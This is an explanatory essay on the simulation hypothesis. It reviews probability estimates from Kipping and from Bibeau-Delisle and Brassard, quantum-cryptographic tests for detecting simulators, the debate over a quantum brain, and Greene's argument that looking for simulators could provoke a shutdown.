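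Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard are still in a better position than Bostrom here, because concluding that almost everyone is simulated casts doubt on the physics that led to the conclusion, while concluding that we are probably real does not. Their view is consistent, but it could be false. There are few simulated people if base reality has our physics and simulations are like the world that runs them. But we could instead be in a small simulation run in a much richer universe.

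### What to count

The astronomer David Kipping of Columbia University also puts the probability that we are simulated below one half, but for a different reason. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020) combines Bostrom's first two outcomes into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious people in them, and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does. He starts with even odds on the two hypotheses and counts realities (the base one and any simulations) instead of people.

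He then takes into account that we have not produced any such simulations. If nobody ever does, this was certain. If there are simulations on many levels, and each reality that runs any runs λ of them, then a fraction (λ − 1)/λ of all realities run none. For λ = 100, the fraction is 0.99. Anyone in such a reality must be simulated, because on this hypothesis base reality does run simulations. The probability that we are simulated is therefore

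0.99 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 49.7%

Kipping treats the fact that we have not run such simulations yet as if it meant our reality never will. But people in base reality also live through a period before the first simulation. This slip hardly affects his figure, because he again gets just under 50% when he repeats the calculation without this evidence.

The answer depends almost entirely on the even starting odds. In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Bostrom said that the result does not conflict with his argument, but called this use of the principle of indifference "rather shaky". He said one could just as well give each of his three original outcomes a probability of one third, which would make the probability of being simulated about a third. Other ways of dividing up the possibilities would give other answers. Kipping himself leans towards the view that we are real, because the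 simulation hypothesis is much more complicated than the alternative.

Kipping doubts whether anyone runs simulations, but accepts that if they do, nearly all realities are simulated. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suppose that civilisations do run simulations, but argue that few people live in them. One could hold both views. If there is a 50% chance that anyone runs simulations, and 1% of people are simulated if they do, the probability of living in a simulation is about 0.5%.

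Counting realities instead of people makes a large difference if simulations have small populations. Suppose a base reality with 100 billion people runs 100 simulations of ten million people each. The simulations contain a billion people in total, so the level ratio is 1%. About 99% of realities are simulated, but only about 1% of people are. Kipping says that counting people would not noticeably change his result if they are evenly distributed among realities, but in this example they are not. People seem the right thing to count, since the indifference principle concerns which observer you are.

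Kipping avoids counting people because it raises the awkward question of which people to include. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard count everyone in a civilisation's history, but we know we live before the mature stage. Leaving out people in the mature stage changes nothing if all simulations run to maturity, because they make up the same share of people at every level. If simulations stop early, it changes the ratio. In the case with seven simulated people for each real one, half of the real people live in the mature stage but nobody in the short simulations does, so there are about fourteen simulated people for each real person at our stage.

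Kipping also discusses a puzzle from the physicist Sean Carroll. Suppose each simulated reality has an even chance of running 100 simulations of its own. Each further level then has fifty times as many realities as the one above, and about 98% of all realities are on the last level, which has too little computing power left to simulate conscious people. So if simulations are common, we probably live in a reality that cannot run them. But we expected simulations to be common because civilisations like ours seemed able to run them.

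Kipping answers that people on the last level could still build very detailed simulations without anyone conscious inside, and would therefore find Bostrom's reasoning as plausible as we do. This explains why they would be mistaken about their own prospects, but not how we could tell that we aren't making the same mistake. Carroll's puzzle is in effect a special case of Birch's objection. The puzzle is much weaker in Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's hierarchy, because each level has at most 1% of the population of the one above. If the ratio is 1%, about 99% of simulated people live on the first simulated level, which can still run simulations.

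Wolpert doubts that anyone can assign a probability to our living in a simulation. In a universe that simulated itself, the same people would be both simulators and simulated, and it is unclear how many times to count them. He also points out that nobody can give equal probability to every member of a countably infinite set of universes. This is a problem for Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard because they average over different laws of physics without saying how much weight each set of laws should get.

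### What running our own simulations would show

Bostrom thinks that if we create ancestor-simulations, we will have to conclude that we live in one. Our success would be strong evidence against the other two outcomes, that civilisations die out first or lose interest. Kipping agrees, because a single such simulation would refute the hypothesis that nobody runs them. We would then be among the realities that run simulations, and few of those may be the base one. If there are five levels, each reality that runs simulations runs 100, and each simulated reality above the last level has an even chance of running them, only about one in 128,000 of the realities that run simulations is the base one.

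Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard draw the opposite conclusion, that we should become more confident that we are real whether or not simulated civilisations run simulations themselves. If simulated civilisations can't run them, or very rarely do, our running them is evidence that we are real. If simulated civilisations do run them, the argument about nesting applies and few people are simulated.

This works only for very large simulations, and they concede that our first ones probably won't be that large. Suppose that our eight billion people simulate a million conscious minds, with an environment cost of 100 and an efficiency of 0.05. Each simulated person would need 2,020 times as much computing as a mind alone. Averaged over everyone alive, that would add about a quarter of a mind's worth of computing per person to the amount needed to simulate our world. This is too little to limit the number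 of simulated people, and anyone simulating us would have little reason to stop it. Simulated civilisations could easily do the same, so our having done it would not show that we are real.

Even running ancestor-simulations in bulk might not be enough. Bostrom's planet-sized computer, shared among eight billion people, would give each of them the power of about 10^16 brains, roughly a billionth of what each mature person has in Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's example. Simulators with the power in that example could run more than five million simulated people for each real one, even if every simulated person had a share in a computer like Bostrom's, as long as simulating the surroundings took little additional power.

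For a mature civilisation, however, their argument is stronger than they make it, because it holds even if simulators stop simulations early. Simulating a person in such a civilisation who uses all the computing power available to them takes at least R_Cal times as much computing as simulating a mind. However simulators divide their resources between long and short simulations, they can run at most f_Ded × f_Eff simulated people of this kind for each real one, which is 0.01 in the example. If we reached that stage, we would know that we were not in a short simulation, so the number of short simulations would no longer matter. We would then have good reason to think we were real, unless our simulators had far more computing power per person than we did. If they had 10,000 times as much, there could again be 100 simulated people for each real one.

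Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, propose building chains of simulations and watching how they develop. They expect that a computer smaller than the universe it simulates, and bound by the same physical laws, will eventually run out of resources, halting every simulation down the chain. An outside programmer could intervene to prevent this, or might not be bound by the same laws. These experiments could not measure the computing power of anyone outside our universe. They might show how much computing it takes to keep a simulated world convincing to its inhabitants before they have powerful computers, and the case for short simulations depends on that figure.

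## Whether simulated people could detect their simulators or hide from them

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that whether simulators could watch us unnoticed depends on what kind of computer runs the simulation, how well it works and how carefully the simulators look.

### Simulations on classical computers

In a flawless simulation on a classical computer, even our quantum experiments would be computed with ordinary bits. The simulators could copy those bits without changing them, so nobody inside the simulation could detect the copying.

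The speed of light would not protect us from the simulators either. It prevents an eavesdropper on Earth from reacting at once to an event on Mars, but places that are far apart in a simulation may be close together in the computer's memory, and the simulators can pause the program for as long as they need to carry information between them.

A flawed simulation might be easier for the people inside it to detect. In video games, programming errors sometimes let objects pass through each other, or stop a character where there is no obstacle. In our world, such errors would look like incoherent laws of physics. Radiation can also flip bits in a computer's memory, and if the simulators' error correction missed some of these flips, physical processes would occasionally go wrong. If part of the computer were more exposed to radiation than the rest, we might learn something about the simulators'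 world from the pattern of errors.

Bostrom is very sceptical of people who say they have seen glitches. Hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports even if the world were not simulated. An error that any laboratory could reproduce would be better evidence. The physicist Zohreh Davoudi and two colleagues proposed looking for signs that space is a grid, as it is in many physics simulations. Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* gives an unusual distribution of energies among cosmic rays as an example of such a sign. Bostrom replies that physicists already use improved grids that remove such traces, so simulators far more advanced than us would be unlikely to leave them.

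### Measuring a quantum simulation

Since they assume that classical computers would be hopelessly slow at simulating quantum physics, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect any simulation of our world to run on a quantum computer. Its simulators could not read everything in it. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum:

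σ_x × σ_p ≥ ħ/2

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Locating an electron to within a hundredth of the width of a hydrogen atom would give it, on average, at least several hundred times the energy needed to break free of the atom. Simulators who measured every electron in a table this precisely would destroy the table.

They could instead measure a small random sample of the qubits, but this would leave noise that people inside might detect. To look for it, they could use BB84, the method of agreeing on a secret key from Bennett and Brassard's *Quantum cryptography* (1984). It has four steps:

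1. Alice chooses a random string of bits and sends Bob one photon for each. For each photon, she also chooses at random between two ways of encoding the bit, called bases. In the rectilinear basis, a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the diagonal basis, the two directions are 45 and 135 degrees.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis that he picks at random. If he picks Alice's basis, he gets her bit. If he picks the other one, his result is random and the photon loses its original polarisation.
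3. They announce publicly which bases they used, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which their bases matched.
4. They compare a random sample of these, perhaps a third. If the sample agrees, they discard it and use the rest as their key.

Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, measures every photon in a randomly chosen basis and sends Bob a new one that matches her result. She picks the wrong basis half the time, and when she does, Bob's result is wrong half the time. Alice and Bob therefore find errors in 25% of the bits they compare. If Eve measures only 4% of the photons, the error rate is 0.04 × 0.25, or 1%.

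Random surveillance by simulators would have the same effect on any photons they measured this way, but it would be easy to detect only if they measured a large fraction of them. If the error rate were 1%, Alice and Bob, using perfect equipment, would need to compare only 500 bits to have a better than 99% chance of seeing an error. But if the simulators measured one photon in a billion, Alice and Bob would find about one error in every four billion bits, which the noise of any real equipment would hide.

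Suppose Alice and Bob do find noise. Cryptographers attribute all of it to an eavesdropper, Eve, because they cannot distinguish the errors she causes from errors in the channel, as *Quantum Error Correcting Codes and the Security Proof of the BB84 Protocol* (2014) explains. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to trust a key, but it doesn't identify the eavesdropper. Alice and Bob should first check their equipment and look for spies. If laboratories everywhere find the same noise, however well they isolate their experiments, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think that either physicists have misunderstood the laws of physics or someone outside the universe is watching.

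Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard compare this to the noise that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not remove from their antenna in the 1960s. The noise turned out to be the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. That precedent suggests new physics would be the better guess, and the noise alone could not rule out new physics.

### Reading thoughts without leaving a trace

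Careful simulators would look for classical information, which usually exists in many copies, rather than measure at random. For example, a printed word depends on the positions of a vast number of ink molecules, so the simulators could read it by roughly measuring a few of them, and the page would look the same afterwards.

BB84 would not work as a way of detecting simulators, because its guarantee that Eve causes errors assumes that she learns which basis Alice used only after measuring the photon. Simulators could read the basis from the settings of Alice's equipment and then measure the photon without disturbing it. They could also leave the photon alone and read the key from Alice's records.

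If thoughts are classical too, simulators could learn which experiments people are planning and avoid disturbing them. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that thoughts are classical, for one physical and two evolutionary reasons.

Quantum states in the brain don't last long enough for it to work as a quantum computer. A quantum computer needs coherence, which means its surroundings must not disturb the quantum state of its parts. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark considered a neuron that is firing and resting at once, which would require about a million sodium ions to be both inside and outside the cell. He calculated that collisions with other ions and water molecules would destroy this state in about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, he calculated 10^-13 seconds. Bibeau-Delisle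 and Brassard put the fastest dynamics within neurons at more than 10^-7 seconds, over a million times longer than the microtubule figure, and signals between neurons generally take over 10^-3 seconds.

Their first evolutionary argument is that a quantum brain would have given our ancestors little advantage. Almost everything we sense and do is classical, so the only benefit would have been faster processing of classical information. Yet people are very bad at the problems quantum computers are known to solve faster, such as factoring large numbers. The second is that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. Wings could develop from membranes that already helped animals glide, but no animal has evolved wheels and axles. A biological quantum computer might need materials that cells don't normally make, and it is hard to see how a partly developed one would be useful.

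The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff hold the best-known opposing view, that consciousness arises when quantum states in microtubules collapse through an effect of gravity. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński reply that Tegmark tested the wrong model. He considered a disturbance in two places along a microtubule at once, whereas the Penrose-Hameroff theory concerns individual proteins in two slightly different shapes at once. With this and other corrections, they calculate that the quantum states last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, and perhaps as long as a tenth of a second if the water around the microtubules is sufficiently ordered.

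The neuroscientist Michael Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, also answers the evolutionary arguments. A quantum memory might store far more than a classical network of the same size, and this would be more useful to an animal than factoring numbers. Microtubules already exist in all animal cells, so they would not have had to evolve for this purpose. Wiest's laboratory found that rats took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic when given a drug that binds to microtubules.

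The rat experiment suggests that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but not that they do so through quantum states. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report signs of quantum effects in microtubules that last about 10^-8 seconds, but most of the evidence comes from outside living brains. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) does not change Tegmark's conclusion about neurons but finds that his figure for microtubules is no longer a strict upper limit. According to Physics World, an experiment under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain made the theory "highly implausible" if it relies on the simplest kind of gravity-related collapse, though more complex versions remain possible.

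Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard wrote in their preprint that no scientific evidence supports a quantum brain. They softened this in the published paper, where they call the classical nature of the mind a postulate and count Penrose among the "serious researchers" who have proposed models of a quantum brain.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's argument about surveillance doesn't depend on the mind being entirely classical. Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing. Whatever happens in microtubules, a thought has to affect which neurons fire before a person can speak or act on it, and simulators could read it then. A quantum mind might keep some details of its thoughts private, but Alice could not plan an experiment, write down a key or tell Bob about either without creating classical information that the simulators could read.

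### The rewiring attack

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard consider whether simulated people could surprise their simulators by basing decisions on quantum measurements, whose results nobody can predict. This might work, but a result would not stay secret once someone had recorded it.

The more ambitious plan is to build a simulated world of our own that runs on encrypted quantum computation, and then move into it. In encrypted quantum computation, a machine processes scrambled qubits without unscrambling them, so its operator learns nothing from them. Only someone with the key can read the result. If this worked, the simulators could end our new world by resetting their computer, but could not see or control what happened in it.

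Alice, a simulated person, cannot hide her data from the simulators by encrypting it, because her encryption device is also part of the simulation. Her data and device exist as qubits and operations in the simulators' quantum computer, which Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard draw as wires running between boxes. The simulators can pause the simulation, disconnect the wires that carry Alice's data to the encryption circuit, and connect them to a circuit that does not encrypt. They can then feed other data into the original circuit, which they can choose based on what they have just learned, and restart the simulation. They can replace her keys in the same way. Alice still sees her device working normally, even though it no longer protects her data.

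The simulators can carry out the attack without breaking any encryption because they control the equipment at both ends. Bennett and Brassard claimed that BB84 was secure even against an opponent with "superior technology and unlimited computing power", as long as nobody violates the known laws of physics, but they were thinking of an opponent who attacks the messages between Alice and Bob. Cryptography depends on Alice having some place of her own where she can choose a key and check a result, which a simulated Alice doesn't have.

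The simulators can't copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one would disturb it. But rewiring lets them take the original and put something else in its place, and they control every instrument Alice could use to notice the change. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard call the attack "unbeatable" in their conclusion, though elsewhere they describe the simulators' advantage as "potentially insurmountable". The attack requires the simulators to find the right wires among everything else in their computer.

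The attack would also work on people who tried to escape. The simulators could intercept the information that encodes these people's minds and put them into another simulation, where they would believe they were safe in their encrypted world.

### What a failed search would show

Simulators who can replace Alice's data can also replace her experimental results. Chalmers told Scientific American that nobody will prove we are not in a simulation, because "any evidence that we get could be simulated".

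In 2017 physicists showed that one method of simulating certain quantum systems on classical computers runs into an obstacle, and newspapers reported this as proof that we do not live in a simulation. Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, pointed out that other classical methods might work. Even a proof that no classical method is efficient would not rule out a simulation, because the simulators might have a quantum computer, or a classical one that takes a trillion years to simulate each of our seconds.

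Experiments could still count against some kinds of simulation. In a comment on the same post, Aaronson suggested that large quantum computers could test whether we live in a world that runs on a classical computer and approximates quantum mechanics only when someone is looking. Factoring would make a good test, because anyone can check the answer by multiplication. If a quantum computer factored numbers far too large for known classical methods to factor in a practical amount of time, crude approximation could not have produced the answers. The simulators would have needed a quantum computer of their own, an unknown classical method or a very long computing time, unless they had tampered with the people checking the answers.

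In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson asks more generally whether a computer could in principle simulate all of physics, and he expects that it could. But even if our physics is uncomputable, a larger universe with uncomputable physics might be simulating ours. Chalmers argued that the question of whether we live in a simulation is meaningful even if no observation could ever bear on it. If we ran a simulation, it would plainly be true that the people in it were simulated, whether or not they could find out. Aaronson responded that he would at most call such a question "pre-meaningful", meaning he would still need an argument that it means anything. Chalmers seems right, but his argument doesn't help the people inside a simulation find out that they are in one.

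Evidence that we are simulated is easier to imagine. Bostrom's example is a window that pops up in front of you and says so. The absence of such evidence counts for little, because most competent simulators would not leave any. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, and that one simulation in ten has flaws that a particular search would find. If the search finds nothing, your estimate should fall only to about 18%:

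(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

### Whether looking is dangerous

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard remark that we can do little to prevent a shutdown except let the simulators watch and "strive to remain entertaining". They joke that angry simulators might send would-be escapers to a "simulated hell", where they would at least know they had been right. They don't argue, however, that searching for simulators is dangerous.

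The philosopher Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) that testing whether we are simulated could be dangerous. If researchers run ancestor-simulations to learn how real civilisations develop, the simulated civilisations have to develop as real ones would. A real civilisation that tests whether it is simulated will find no sign of simulators, unless the test misleads it. If a simulated civilisation finds such a sign, its history will diverge from any real history, and the simulators may end a simulation that is no longer useful to them. Greene also made the argument in a New York Times column, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation? Let's Not Find Out* (2019), where he warned that the results would be either boring or extremely dangerous.

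Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a test that could settle the question, though he doubts that anyone could design one, since simulators could fake the results. He thinks philosophical arguments about simulation are safe, because real and simulated civilisations would both come up with them and reach the same conclusions.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to the column in *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that the simulators could react to our discovery only if they were already watching us, and that a monitor able to follow a whole planet "probably reads the New York Times". The simulators would therefore know about the experiment years in advance and could correct the flaw or fake the result. He added that they have probably run many other civilisations that thought of the same test. They may well have wondered whether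 they are simulated themselves, so they would expect a realistic civilisation to ask the same question. Alexander took more seriously the risk that we might use too much computing power.

His reply holds if the simulators watch closely and want to keep our world going. Simulators who never look would not notice a discovery. The remaining danger is from simulators who watch only a little. One of Alexander's readers imagined a graduate student who runs many simulations and relies on a few automatic checks. If one of those checks detected that we had found out, the student might find it easier to discard our world and start another than to repair it. Greene's argument therefore requires simulators who are careful enough to detect our discovery but not to prevent it, and who care whether our history stays realistic.
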